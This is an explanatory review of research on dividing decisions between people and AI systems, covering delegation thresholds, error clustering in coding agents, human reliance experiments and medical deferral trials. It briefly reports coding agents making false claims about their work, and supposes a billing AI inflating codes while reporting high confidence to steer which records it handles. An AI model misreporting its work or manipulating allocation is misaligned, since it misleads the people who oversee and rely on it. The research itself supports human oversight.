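If the AI recommends putting 80% of a fund in shares, the organisation's validated reference process recommends 40%, and α is 0.25, the fund puts 50% in shares. This weighted average works for amounts of money, but not for yes-or-no decisions such as whether to delete a database.

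The model weighs the expected gain against several penalties. One is for giving the AI authority while beliefs are risky, which Dixon measures by "Belief-at-Risk":

BaR = H × (1 + D) × C

*H* is how evenly the belief is spread over the states, *D* is how much the belief has just changed, and *C* is the expected loss in the states considered possible. Another penalty rises with the squared distance from the reference recommendation. If *G* is the expected gain from following the AI completely and *d* is the distance between the two recommendations, and we ignore the other penalties and future effects, the best share is

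α = (G − λ₁ × BaR)/(2λ₂d²)

as long as this lies between 0 and 1. Here λ₁ and λ₂ are the weights of the two penalties. The AI gets partial authority because each further step away from the reference costs more than the last. The full model also allows for the effect of today's share on later decisions, and chooses from a limited set of shares.

Dixon compared this policy with five simpler ones: a fixed share, a threshold on the AI's reported confidence, a share based only on past reliability, "Bayesian shrinkage", which pulls decisions towards the reference, and a rule modelled on SR 11-7, the US guidance on model risk in banks. All six used the same beliefs and the same simulated markets. The score in this table is a "governance utility", which rewards gains from the AI and penalises risky delegation, switching and intervention:

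| Quality of the AI | Best policy | Score | Second best | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistently poor | Bayesian shrinkage | −0.0016 | Dixon's policy | −0.0022 |
| Unstable | Dixon's policy | 0.0482 | SR 11-7 style | 0.0389 |
| Improving | Dixon's policy | 0.0557 | SR 11-7 style | 0.0077 |
| High | Dixon's policy | 0.0472 | SR 11-7 style | −0.0042 |

The comparison favours Dixon's policy, because it is the only one designed to maximise this kind of score. On return relative to risk, Dixon's policy tied with the simple confidence threshold for the best average rank. Shrinkage did best even on the governance score when the AI was persistently poor, so an organisation that knows its AI is poor doesn't need the more complex model.

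A separate set of simulations gives the average annual growth of the investments, which is easier to interpret:

| Quality of the AI | Reference alone | AI alone | Dixon's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% |
| Fragile, then fails | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% |
| Improving | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Perfect | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% |

The policy prevents most of the damage from a failing AI but gives up much of the gain from a good one.

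Dixon also reports that the AI's share doesn't change when only its reported confidence changes. This is true by construction, because reported confidence affects neither the belief nor the reward. In a test on historical market data, the share stayed at exactly 76.1%, which confirms that the program follows the equations. It doesn't show that ignoring confidence is wise, since doing so wastes information when the AI's confidence is well calibrated.

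Another test on the historical data is less reassuring. As the researcher restored the AI's evidence from a deliberately degraded version to the original, supposedly better one, the policy raised the AI's share of authority from 26% to 76%, as intended. But the investments' ratio of return to risk fell from 1.54 to −0.08.

### Errors that lead to more errors

The programmer in the earlier example treated an error as a sign that the agent was struggling. An error can also cause the next one, if the agent goes on to rely on a false claim it has made. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, represent this with a *Hawkes process*, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of later events. With one type of error and a simple pattern of decay, the error rate at time *t* is

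λ(t) = μ + Σ a × e^(−b(t − t_i))

where μ is the normal rate, the sum covers all past errors at times *t_i*, *a* is the increase after an error, and *b* is how quickly the increase fades.

Suppose an agent normally makes 0.1 errors per minute, and each error raises that rate by a = 0.3, an increase that decays exponentially at b = 0.5 per minute. The rate jumps to 0.4 after an error and falls to 0.21 two minutes later. Each error directly causes a/b = 0.6 more on average, and those cause others, so an initial error leads to an average of 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 errors, including itself. If each error costs $60, the expected cost of an initial error and those that follow from it is $150. If the programmer's own errors don't cause more errors, the delegation threshold rises from 1 − 15/60 = 0.75 to 1 − 15/150 = 0.90.

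Logs of real AI agents provide the evidence that errors cluster. Yan and colleagues examined 163 sessions by coding agents on GitHub and distinguished wrong actions from false claims. In one session, an agent tried to open a script at the wrong location after an earlier search had found the right one. Three minutes later, it reported that a setup step was missing, although it had already seen that step in the code.

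The researchers fitted two models to 85 of the sessions, one with a memory of past errors and one without, and tested both on the other 78. The model with memory predicted the timing of errors better, by 10.0 units of log-likelihood (90% interval 3.0 to 17.6). Averaged over the 52 errors in the test sessions, this is a likelihood about 21% higher per error. Memory also improved predictions across 950 benchmark runs, in which the researchers counted 270 failures, such as calls to tools that didn't exist.

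This evidence is preliminary. Only eight of the 78 test sessions contained more than one error, the error labels are provisional, and an earlier test on 26 sessions found a smaller improvement in timing that could be due to chance. Clustering also doesn't prove that one error causes another, because a difficult task could produce several independently. A supervisor would need to know which is happening, because correcting the first error would stop a chain of errors but wouldn't make a difficult task easier.

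Yan and colleagues' results on how to respond to clustering all come from simulation. Their policy chooses when to switch control, and how to work and how carefully to check when the human is in control. They assume that checking reduces the extra errors that follow earlier ones but not the normal error rate, and they don't test this against the logs.

The policy sets the rate at which a switch occurs, not its exact moment. With full information, the best rate is

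ν = (gain from switching − switching fee)/κ

if the gain is larger than the fee, and zero otherwise. κ penalises high switching rates. With the paper's fee of 0.2 and κ of 0.3, a gain of 0.5 gives a rate of 1, so the average wait is one unit of time in a project that lasts eight. The fee again creates two thresholds, because neither side gives up control for a gain smaller than 0.2. The random delay makes the policy unsuitable for emergencies, and Yan and colleagues say that critical errors may need a separate immediate override.

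A reinforcement learning algorithm learned the policy from simulated projects. It saw when past errors had occurred, but not the true error rate. The scores combine the project's value with the costs of work, supervision, risk and switching. Only the differences between them are meaningful, and higher is better:

| Policy | AI in control at the start | Human in control at the start |
|---|---|---|
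| Near-optimal policy with full information | −93.3 | −94.2 |
| Learned policy with error memory | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Learned policy without that memory | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| Always the AI | −98.1 | – |
| Always the human | – | −96.0 |

The learned policy beat constant AI control by 4.5 points and constant human control by 1.4. Without a memory of when errors occurred, it did worse than constant human control. The same memory didn't help with two other learning algorithms, so the benefit depends on the training method. The comparison uses only one trained version of each policy, so another training run might give a different gap.

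The researchers then changed one condition at a time and trained a new policy for each. The table gives the share of time under human control:

| Condition | AI in control at the start | Human in control at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Errors raise later error rates half as much | 0.9% | 5.3% |
| Baseline | 46.4% | 58.4% |
| Errors raise later error rates 1.5 times as much | 73.6% | 98.1% |
| Fixed cost of human control 25% lower | 76.0% | 99.6% |
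| Fixed cost of human control 25% higher | 13.7% | 19.1% |
| Switching fee doubled | 43.0% | 82.5% |

Stronger clustering makes human control more valuable because checking prevents more follow-up errors. Projects even averaged slightly fewer errors with the strongest clustering than with the weakest (5.1 versus 5.6 when the AI started in control), because the human was in control for much longer.

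The policy is just as sensitive to the cost of human time. An organisation that overestimates this cost by 25% could leave the AI in control for most of a project that a human should mostly direct. With the doubled switching fee, the human is in control for almost twice as much of the time when the human starts as when the AI starts, although the task and the AI are the same. An organisation with high switching costs should therefore choose carefully who starts.

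The simulated supervisor learns of each error as soon as it happens, but in the GitHub logs, evidence that a claim was false sometimes appeared only later in the session. A supervisor who finds out late would take over after the error rate had already risen, and might hand back control during a period that only seemed free of errors. Yan and colleagues suggest that such delays could make it worthwhile to keep the human in control for longer.

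## Do people delegate as the models advise?

In most of the simulations so far, programs rather than people decided when to delegate. A person who applies the threshold rule has to estimate her own accuracy and the AI's, then weigh the effort that delegating would save. She can get any of these wrong, and an experiment can identify which only if it compares her performance with a standard she could have met.

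### A fair benchmark

Researchers usually say that people rely on an AI appropriately if they follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. This standard judges people by facts they didn't have. If the AI is 90% likely to be right on a record, the hospital should delegate it, but the standard counts that decision as overreliance if the AI then gets the record wrong.

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) instead compare people with a rational decision-maker who has the same information. She sees the case, the person's own answer and the AI's answer, and knows how often each answer is right in such cases. She follows whichever answer has the higher expected payoff.

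Suppose the coder and the AI disagree on 100 records. On 40 of them, the AI is right 80% of the time and the coder 10%. On the other 60, the AI is right 20% of the time and the coder 70%. The coder could tell the two kinds apart, but she follows the AI on 25 records of each kind. The expected results are:

| Rule | Records right |
|---|---|
| Always follow the AI | 44 |
| Always follow the coder | 46 |
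| Rational decision-maker | 74 |
| Rational decision-maker who must follow the AI on 50 records | 69 |
| What the coder actually does | 51 |

The rational decision-maker follows the AI on only 40 records. If forced to follow it on 50, as the coder does, the rational decision-maker would get 5 fewer right answers, which Guo and colleagues call the *reliance loss*. The coder gets a further 18 fewer because she follows the AI on the wrong records, and this is the *discrimination loss*. Telling her to trust the AI less would address only the smaller loss. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the most that combining the human and the AI could add, here 74 − 46 = 28.

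They applied this method to three earlier experiments. In the first, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law school admission questions with an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had made people follow the AI too often. People did follow it too often, but most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In the second, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better than people that even the rational decision-maker hardly improved on it, so the experiment was a poor test of whether people and AI can complement each other. In the third, by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss.

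The main estimates probably exaggerate the discrimination loss. Almost every case in the data was unique, so the rational decision-maker in effect knew how each one turned out. Guo and colleagues report that their conclusions also held with a more cautious method that groups similar cases. But their payoffs count only answer quality, so someone who sensibly follows the AI to save effort also appears to incur a loss.

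### Knowing one's own accuracy

To delegate well, a person who knows only the AI's average accuracy has to recognise which cases she is likely to get wrong. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022) found in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* that people are bad at this. In their first experiment, from 2018, 449 online workers each sorted 100 images, choosing from ten categories per image, and earned 5 cents for every right answer. Some could hand any image to an AI classifier, knowing its overall accuracy but not seeing its answer.

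The researchers also calculated what would happen if the AI did the delegating. Whenever its score for its best answer was below 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone, they counted the person's answer instead. In 2021 they ran a similar comparison with blurred images, which were harder than those the AI had trained on:

| Images | People alone | AI alone | People delegate to AI | AI delegates to people |
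|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 71.7% | 77.0% | 74.0% | 87.0% |
| Blurred | 48.1% | 54% | 51.2% | about 63% |

With clear images, people who could delegate did worse than the AI alone, and their small gain over people who couldn't delegate could be due to chance. If each image had gone to a person or AI that would get it right, whenever there was one, accuracy would have been 89.9%. The AI alone was 77% accurate, and its simple rule raised that to 87%.

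A second experiment, with 453 workers, tested why people delegated badly. The workers rated their certainty about each image from 1 to 4. On images they kept, they were right 43%, 52%, 68% and 87% of the time at the four levels. Since the AI was right on 77% of images, the researchers advised one group to delegate unless their certainty was 4. For another group, the computer applied this rule automatically:

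| Group | Images delegated | Images right |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 13.1% | 74.8% |
| Rule explained | 34.2% | 76.7% |
| Rule enforced | 33.5% | 77.5% |

The workers who heard the rule delegated far more, so they weren't refusing to use the AI. But even enforcing the rule only raised accuracy to about the AI's own level. The problem was the 41 images that fewer than 70% of people classified correctly on their own. Among these, people felt about as certain on the hardest images as on the easier ones, so they delegated almost at random. On the other 59 images, they felt less certain the harder the image was.

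This looks mostly like what Guo and colleagues call discrimination loss. Delegating more often gained two or three points, while the AI's way of choosing images in the first experiment gained almost ten more.

### Beliefs about the AI

Someone who uses one assistant for many tasks also has to estimate its accuracy at each of them. In an experiment by Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, 240 US adults each did ten grammar checks, ten travel-planning tasks and ten questions about images, in an order that varied. The researchers scripted the AI's answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on images. Each time, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the right answer and estimated the AI's chance of getting the next one right.

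Experience with one task affected expectations for the next. If a participant's final estimate for one task was 10 points higher, their starting estimate for the next was about 3 points higher. Suppose the hospital's AI also drafts letters. A coder who considers it 90% reliable at letters would initially rate its coding about 9 points higher than if she considered it 60% reliable at letters. That could raise her estimate from 70% to 79%, above the hospital's threshold of 75%, before she has seen it code any records.

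Biswas and colleagues treat it as irrational for people to carry over any beliefs about an AI system's accuracy from one task to another. This seems too strict, because a system's accuracy on one task is usually some evidence of its accuracy on another, and participants couldn't know that the researchers had fixed each accuracy separately. The experiment shows that beliefs carry over between tasks, but not how much of this is a mistake.

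The evidence of a mistake is clearer within a task. After result number *t*, a rational person's estimate should change by

(result − previous estimate)/(S + t)

Here the result is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and *S* is how firmly the person held their first estimate. If that estimate was 60%, *S* is 9 and the AI gets its first answer wrong, the estimate should fall by 6 points. Participants changed their estimates by only about half as much as the formula requires. *S* was calculated from their own advance predictions of how one right or wrong answer would change their estimates, so they changed them less than those predictions implied.

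Participants weighed the right things when deciding whether to delegate. A 10-point rise in their estimate of the AI's accuracy multiplied the odds of delegating by about 1.21, and a 10-point rise in their confidence in themselves multiplied the odds by about 0.86. The two effects nearly cancel, as they should under the threshold rule, which depends on the gap between the two accuracies. But under that rule, people should switch abruptly from never delegating to always delegating, and participants changed gradually. On these estimates, someone who delegates 10% of the time when sure the AI is wrong would delegate only 43% of the time when sure it is right.

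Experts who could watch an AI work for longer did better. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran 24 quiz matches in which 23 experienced players worked with 16 AI agents. On some questions, any player or agent could interrupt with an answer. A right answer earned 10 points, while a wrong one could lose 5 and shut the whole team out of the question. Players couldn't see an agent's answer in advance, but they could mute the agent for the rest of the game. The researchers recorded 387 of these delegation decisions.

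Eight of the nine teams scored higher than they would have without muting any agents, and they achieved 79% of the gain available to a team with perfect foresight. Only 9% of decisions to mute came at the best moment, while 73% came too late and 18% came too early. The early ones came almost ten questions too soon on average, in a game of 20. Perfect foresight is an unfair standard, though, for the reason Guo and colleagues give. A team with a new agent had to hear some of the agent's answers before judging it, so some of the delay was reasonable.

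On other questions, the team first agreed on an answer, then saw two agents' answers, stated confidence and explanations before making a final choice. These questions produced 1,440 decisions. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. At least one of the two agents was right 77.6% of the time, so the teams did better than they would have by always picking the right agent. According to the published paper, they failed to adopt a correct suggestion in 3.7% of opportunities, and the AI misled them in 1.5%. The preprint, the source of the more detailed figures here, gives these rates as 3.9% and 1.7%.

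When one agent agreed with a team's wrong first answer and the other agent gave the correct answer, the team failed to adopt the correct answer 60.7% of the time. Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, but staying with the first answer could be sensible. Suppose that when a team and one agent agree against the other agent, the majority is right in 80 cases out of 100 and the other agent is right in the remaining 20. A rational team with no other evidence would always stay with the majority, and would miss the correct answer in all 20 of those cases. To show a bias, the researchers would have to compare the teams with a rational decision-maker on all cases with this kind of split, including those where the majority was right.

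### Effort and the wish to decide

The image experiments also suggest that people give too little weight to their own effort. Delegating an image took one click, and workers earned 5 cents for a correct answer whether it was theirs or the AI's. Even on the kept images they felt most certain about, they were right only 10 percentage points more often than the AI's average. If the AI did equally well on those images, keeping one earned about half a cent for roughly half a minute's work, or around 50 cents an hour. Anyone who valued their time at more than that should have delegated all 100 images, but workers without advice delegated 13 on average. They may have thought they were supposed to do the work themselves, or feared losing their pay if they didn't.

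People may also delegate too little because they want to make the decision themselves. *Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) reports two laboratory experiments, on hiring and on forecasting, in which people could delegate to an AI or to another person. Participants delegated too little to both, even after learning that both performed better than they did. They were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the person, so distrust of AI can't be the whole explanation. In the threshold formula, the wish to decide is the value of control, *v*. If an experiment is scored only on right answers, keeping a decision for this reason is counted as a mistake.

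People can also adjust how much control they keep during a task. In *Understanding Mode Switching in Human-AI Collaboration* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025), eight chess players each played a game with an AI partner. On every turn, the player either chose which type of piece to move and let the AI choose the move, or the reverse. In 381 decisions, players used the two modes almost equally often and switched 133 times. Their gaze was more spread out over the board before a switch, and the position's difficulty also differed between turns with and without a switch.

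Frequent switching fits the models from the previous section, because switching had almost no downside for these players, so the two thresholds should be close together. But the researchers didn't calculate which mode would have been better on each turn, so the experiment can't show whether the players switched at the right times. The experiment does cast doubt on surveys of people's willingness to delegate, since only three of the eight players chose modes as they had said they would.

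A program that used gaze, facial expression and features of the game predicted switches with an F1 score of 0.65. If that score is for switches alone, always predicting a switch would score about 0.52. The program might help a system detect when a player wants to change modes, but it would need much more testing because the data came from eight players at one chess club.

### Training the delegator

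Of the possible causes of bad delegation, poor knowledge of one's own accuracy has the strongest evidence, because people still delegated the wrong images even when they followed a sensible rule. Self-knowledge may matter less as AI improves. If the image classifier had been right 97% of the time and people had still delegated 13% of images at random, they would have been right on only about 75%. Almost all of the shortfall would come from delegating too rarely, which an instruction to delegate everything would fix.

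Training has had mixed results on tasks where both the person and the AI still make many mistakes. Explaining the delegation rule to workers who classified images raised their accuracy by 1.9 percentage points, but this gain could be due to chance. In another experiment with 289 workers, Fügener and colleagues showed one group the right answer and the AI's answer after every image. This group delegated 12.4% of images, while the group without feedback delegated 12.0%, and feedback did not improve accuracy. Both groups were right on only about 54% of images, far fewer than in 2018, which may mean that many workers weren't paying much attention.

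*Enhancing AI Use*, a later experiment with 56,000 choices about images, had more success by combining two kinds of information:

| What people saw | Images delegated |
|---|---|
| Neither | 19.5% |
| The AI's certainty, before choosing | 25.0% |
| Whether the AI was right, after choosing | 17.5% |
| Both | 29.2% |

People who saw both were also better at choosing which images to delegate. The extra benefit of seeing both was clear only in the second half of the images, presumably because people needed practice to learn what the AI's certainty meant. According to the supplement, people with a greater need for control delegated less, and better information may not change that. Nobody seems to have repeated these image experiments with a current language model.

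The quiz teams also improved over the tournament. Their share of wrong final answers fell from 28% to 18%, and when their two agents disagreed, the share of cases in which they chose the right one rose from 27% to 75%. There was no comparison group and each round had its own theme, so easier questions, rather than practice, could explain part of the improvement. Teams that were better at the quiz were not reliably better at using AI, so a hospital's best coders may not be its best delegators.

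### Letting the system allocate cases

If the AI allocates the cases, people no longer have to judge their own accuracy on each one. In the first image experiment, this helped even when the person paired with the AI was weak at the task. Only 3 of the 146 pairs did worse than the AI alone. With blurred images, the AI's accuracy fell by 23 points, but letting it allocate the cases still did better than either people alone or the AI alone at every cutoff below 0.95.

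The researchers calculated these results after the people had classified all 100 images, by working out whose answers would count. In real use, people would see only the images that were hard for the AI, and they might get tired or bored.

The AI in that experiment was also well calibrated on clear images, where its scores implied an accuracy of 76.9% and it got 77% right. But in the quiz, when the agents and players disagreed, the agents' stated confidence was hardly better than chance at picking the right answer, so allocating those questions by confidence would have gained almost nothing. The players, who could read the explanations and draw on their own knowledge, more than made up for the agents' errors. The quiz agents ran on older models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but calibration still varies between tasks, so a hospital should first test it on its own records.

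Letting the AI allocate the records is also risky if its aims are in doubt, because an AI that favours expensive codes could report high confidence on the records where it inflates the bill. The hospital could guard against this by having a separate program allocate the records, as in learning to defer.

People could still decide which kinds of records the system may handle and what threshold it should use. These choices depend on costs and values, and people can make them without knowing which individual records they would get wrong. The experiments here didn't test this division of labour, but it would address the main failure in the image experiments while leaving people some of the control they seem to want.

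## Tests of delegation rules on medical cases

People lost a few cents or points when they made mistakes in the image and quiz experiments. Medicine is a more demanding test of the same rules, because screening programmes handle many similar cases, later tests reveal many of the errors, and researchers can time each reading. The medical examples so far were limited. Huang and colleagues' calculation covered one clinician's 38 cases, and Kumar and Chakraborty's abstract on clinical coding left out the costs. Larger studies, listed from weakest to strongest evidence, have replayed old cases, run experiments with working radiologists, and randomised women in a national screening programme.

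### Replaying old cases

In a replay, researchers take cases that clinicians have already decided, add an AI's scores, and calculate what a delegation rule would have done. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) reports a replay test of CoDoC, a system from Google. CoDoC leaves the diagnostic AI unchanged, which matters because regulators may not allow a hospital to retrain it. For each past case, CoDoC learns from the AI's score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis, established by a biopsy, for example.

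Take breast screening, and a narrow band of scores just above the AI's cut-off for recalling a woman for more tests. The AI would recall every woman in the band, so clinicians can change the outcome only by clearing some of them. Let *H* be the share of all healthy women who are in this band and whom clinicians would clear. Let *K* be the share of all women with cancer who are in it and whom clinicians would clear by mistake. If λ is the weight on finding cancers and 1 − λ the weight on clearing healthy women, clinicians should get the band when

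(1 − λ) × H > λ × K

Suppose *H* is 1.6% and *K* is 0.3%. The clinicians should decide if the weights are equal, but the AI should decide if λ is 0.9, because 0.1 × 1.6 is less than 0.9 × 0.3. The AI clears everyone below the cut-off, so the comparison is between the cancers clinicians would find and the false alarms they would add.

Positive cases are rare, so raw counts in each band are unreliable. CoDoC smooths the counts across neighbouring scores before comparing them. The smoothing made little difference with large datasets but gave better results than a plain search for cut-offs when data was scarce.

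The main British test used mammograms from 25,856 women, 414 of whom had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. In Britain two readers examine each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements. CoDoC could fall back on one reader or on this whole process:

| Who decides | Cancers found | Healthy women cleared | Readings per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader | 62.7% | 92.8% | 1 |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
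| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| CoDoC with one reader | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.15 |
| CoDoC with double reading | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |

CoDoC with double reading as the fallback found about as many cancers as double reading alone, using a third as many readings. False alarms fell by about a fifth based on these rounded figures, though the reduction given in the abstract is 25%.

The researchers set the AI's own cut-off halfway between the cut-off at which it matched the clinicians' rate of finding cancers and the one at which it matched their rate of clearing healthy women. The AI's cut-off therefore roughly reflected how the clinicians weighed missed cancers against false alarms. The researchers then tuned the deferral bands to improve one of the two rates while keeping the other about the same. CoDoC can include a penalty for using clinicians, but the study did not address how large it should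 be.

The choice of settings still implies a weighting of missed cancers against needless recalls. Another version with double reading found 71.0% of cancers and cleared 95.1% of healthy women. Per 1,000 women, it found 0.43 more cancers than the version in the table and caused 18 more needless recalls. A programme that prefers it is treating a missed cancer as at least 41 times as bad as a needless recall.

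Dvijotham and colleagues also describe CoDoC with one reader as more accurate than double reading. Per 1,000 women, it misses about 0.5 more cancers and avoids about four false alarms, so it is more accurate only if a missed cancer is less than eight times as bad as a false alarm. They treated the two detection rates as equivalent because their tests allowed a difference of up to five percentage points. This version saves nearly 2,000 readings per 1,000 women, which might justify the extra missed cancers, but a programme would have to be open about accepting them.

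In a US dataset, CoDoC detected 96.7% of cancers, the same rate as the radiologists. It cleared 90.9% of healthy women, compared with the radiologists' 84.5%, and cut readings by 53%. But the test set contained only about 30 cancers, so one more miss would have lowered the detection rate by three points.

Researchers also tested CoDoC with five commercial AI systems that read chest X-rays from nearly 24,000 people in Dhaka to decide who needed a tuberculosis test. With three of the systems, CoDoC cleared 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points more of the people without tuberculosis than the AI did alone, and radiologists read between a quarter and a third of the X-rays. CoDoC did not improve on the two strongest systems, which may be the most useful result for a delegator. It still barely improved on them when the researchers allowed up to ten deferral bands and trained it on the test answers themselves.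 Radiologists may have been right on some X-rays that the AI got wrong, but the AI's score could not be used to identify which ones. A hospital can run the same check on its own records before paying for a deferral system.

All these results use decisions that clinicians made while handling their normal mix of cases, so they can't show how the same clinicians would perform on a day of mostly difficult cases. Google DeepMind (2023) called the medical setting hypothetical.

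Later studies applied the idea to other diseases, again with stored cases. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* split liver scans between an AI and radiologists, which reduced the number radiologists had to assess by 74% to 92%. The AI was better at early scarring and the radiologists at cirrhosis, the kind of difference that makes splitting worthwhile.

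*CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* compared simple rules for combining an AI with one emergency physician on chest X-rays. Raising an alert when either the AI or the physician flagged a problem caught 90% of problems and gave a false alarm on 10% of normal findings. Requiring both to flag it caught only 45%, with false alarms on 0.5%. The reported rates imply that about 17% of the findings were real problems, so alerting when either flags a problem is the better of these two rules if a miss is at least slightly worse than a false alarm.

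### Showing radiologists the AI's answer

A replay assumes that the clinician and the AI work separately, but hospitals more often show the AI's prediction to the clinician. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested this arrangement with 227 professional radiologists and chest X-rays from 324 past patients. They varied whether a radiologist saw the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. Some radiologists read the same X-ray with and without the AI, in most cases at least two weeks apart. The researchers used the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the right answer, since many of the conditions being assessed have no definitive test.

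The AI on its own was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, their estimates moved towards those predictions, but their accuracy didn't improve on average, and they took about 4% longer. Seeing the clinical history did help, so the radiologists could use information that the AI lacked.

The average hides gains and losses. The AI helped when it was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when it was unsure. Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how radiologists update their estimates:

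log-odds with AI = 0.26 × evidence from the AI + 0.88 × own log-odds

The log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p). An ideal radiologist would give both terms a weight of 1 and count only the part of the AI's evidence that was new to her. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight and also treated it as independent of their own, a mistake that Amin and colleagues call correlation neglect.

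Suppose 15% of patients have a certain condition. A radiologist thinks one patient is 20% likely to have it, and the AI's estimate is 40%. Because the AI's estimate is well above the 15% average, the radiologist in this model raises hers to 29%. But if she and the AI both reacted to the same faint shadow, she has counted it twice. In the experiment, radiologists raised their estimates when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, although an ideal reader would on average have lowered them.

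Underweighting the AI would only have reduced the benefit, but double counting can push a radiologist in the wrong direction. The researchers estimate that it did so in 22.5% of readings. Those readings got worse, as did a larger group in which the radiologist moved in the right direction but could overshoot. The remaining quarter improved just enough to offset the losses in both groups.

### Why splitting the cases can do better

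An invented example shows what this means for delegation. Out of 100 X-rays, the AI is confident about 60 and unsure about 40:

| | Right on the 60 | Right on the 40 | Total right | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 95% | 60% | 81 | 0 |
| Radiologist alone | 85% | 80% | 83 | 100 |
| Radiologist who sees the AI's answer | 90% | 74% | 84 | 100 |
| AI takes the 60, radiologist alone takes the 40 | 95% | 80% | 89 | 40 |

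Seeing the AI's answer helps the radiologist on the 60 cases, but she still does worse than the AI. It makes her worse on the 40 cases than she was alone. Letting the AI decide the 60 and the radiologist decide the 40 without seeing its answer avoids both losses, and she reads 60 fewer cases.

Agarwal and colleagues used their data to calculate the best way to divide cases between the AI and radiologists. For each level of the AI's prediction, they chose the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist with the AI, whichever had the lowest expected cost. They set the cost of a radiologist's reading at $10, about what they had paid. They treated a false alarm as half as bad as a miss, a ratio they inferred from when the radiologists recommended treatment or follow-up. They didn't know what a miss costs in dollars, so they tried a range of values.

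If a miss costs $100, radiologists must prevent the equivalent of one miss in every ten readings to be worth their cost, and the AI should decide almost every case. If a miss costs enough, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. Ideal readers should see the prediction in every case they take.

The researchers calculated this policy but didn't test it on new cases. It also covers one condition at a time. If the AI handles one condition but a radiologist must still check the same X-ray for another, the hospital saves little or no reading time.

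Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the study's authors, and the physician Eric Topol have since argued for clearly separating the work of AI from that of radiologists, according to a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025). The data support this for radiologists who combine evidence badly, but not for everyone, since 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI. The study cites a 2026 analysis which found that radiologists who judged their own accuracy well gained more. Training radiologists could therefore make assistance worthwhile again.

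### A split tested on new people

Two of the same economists later directly tested splitting cases between people and AI, but in fact-checking rather than medicine. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) first had 1,501 people judge whether statements were true while seeing GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each was true. They used the answers to calculate *V(x)*, the share of statements people judged correctly when the AI's estimate was *x*. The AI alone would be right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger, and it should decide where this exceeds *V(x)*.

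The two were equal at 0.33 and 0.69. At 0.50, people were right 62% of the time and the AI would have been guessing. The rule therefore gave people the statements between 0.33 and 0.69, and the AI the rest. When people wouldn't see the AI's estimate, the best cut-offs were nearly the same. The researchers then tried several arrangements on a new group of 2,000 people:

| Who decides | Statements right | Human time per statement |
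|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People who see the AI's estimate | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI alone | 73.3% | 0 |
| Split, people don't see the estimate | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| Split, people see the estimate | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

This is a real test of a threshold rule because the researchers fixed the cut-offs before the second group started. The split beat every arrangement without one, and showing people the estimate as well made no clear difference. Unlike the radiologists, these people benefited from the AI when they judged every statement. Their main weakness was overconfidence in their own information.

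The cut-offs do not account for human time. Compared with the AI alone, either split takes about 20 minutes of human time for each error it prevents, so an organisation that considers preventing an error worth less than 20 minutes of human time should let the AI decide every case.

Involving people also helps less as the AI improves. GPT-5.6 Sol with web access was right on 86.4% of statements by itself. With this model, the same method would give people 13.9% of statements instead of 45.5%, with a negligible gain over full automation. The researchers checked 20 of the model's apparent errors and found that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels, so the gain from involving people may be even smaller.

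### A randomised trial in breast screening

The Swedish trial MASAI measured what happened to real patients. According to Lund University, which ran the trial, an AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Women in the comparison group had the usual double reading without AI.

The final results are in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. These are the errors that matter most to a delegator, and they become visible only if researchers wait. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives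 the size of each group, HealthDay (2026) the interval cancers, and epocrates the rates for double reading and for healthy women:

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | about 80% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The 80% figure follows from the other figures and an earlier report on the trial. According to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026), earlier papers had found 29% more cancers detected at screening and 44% less reading work.

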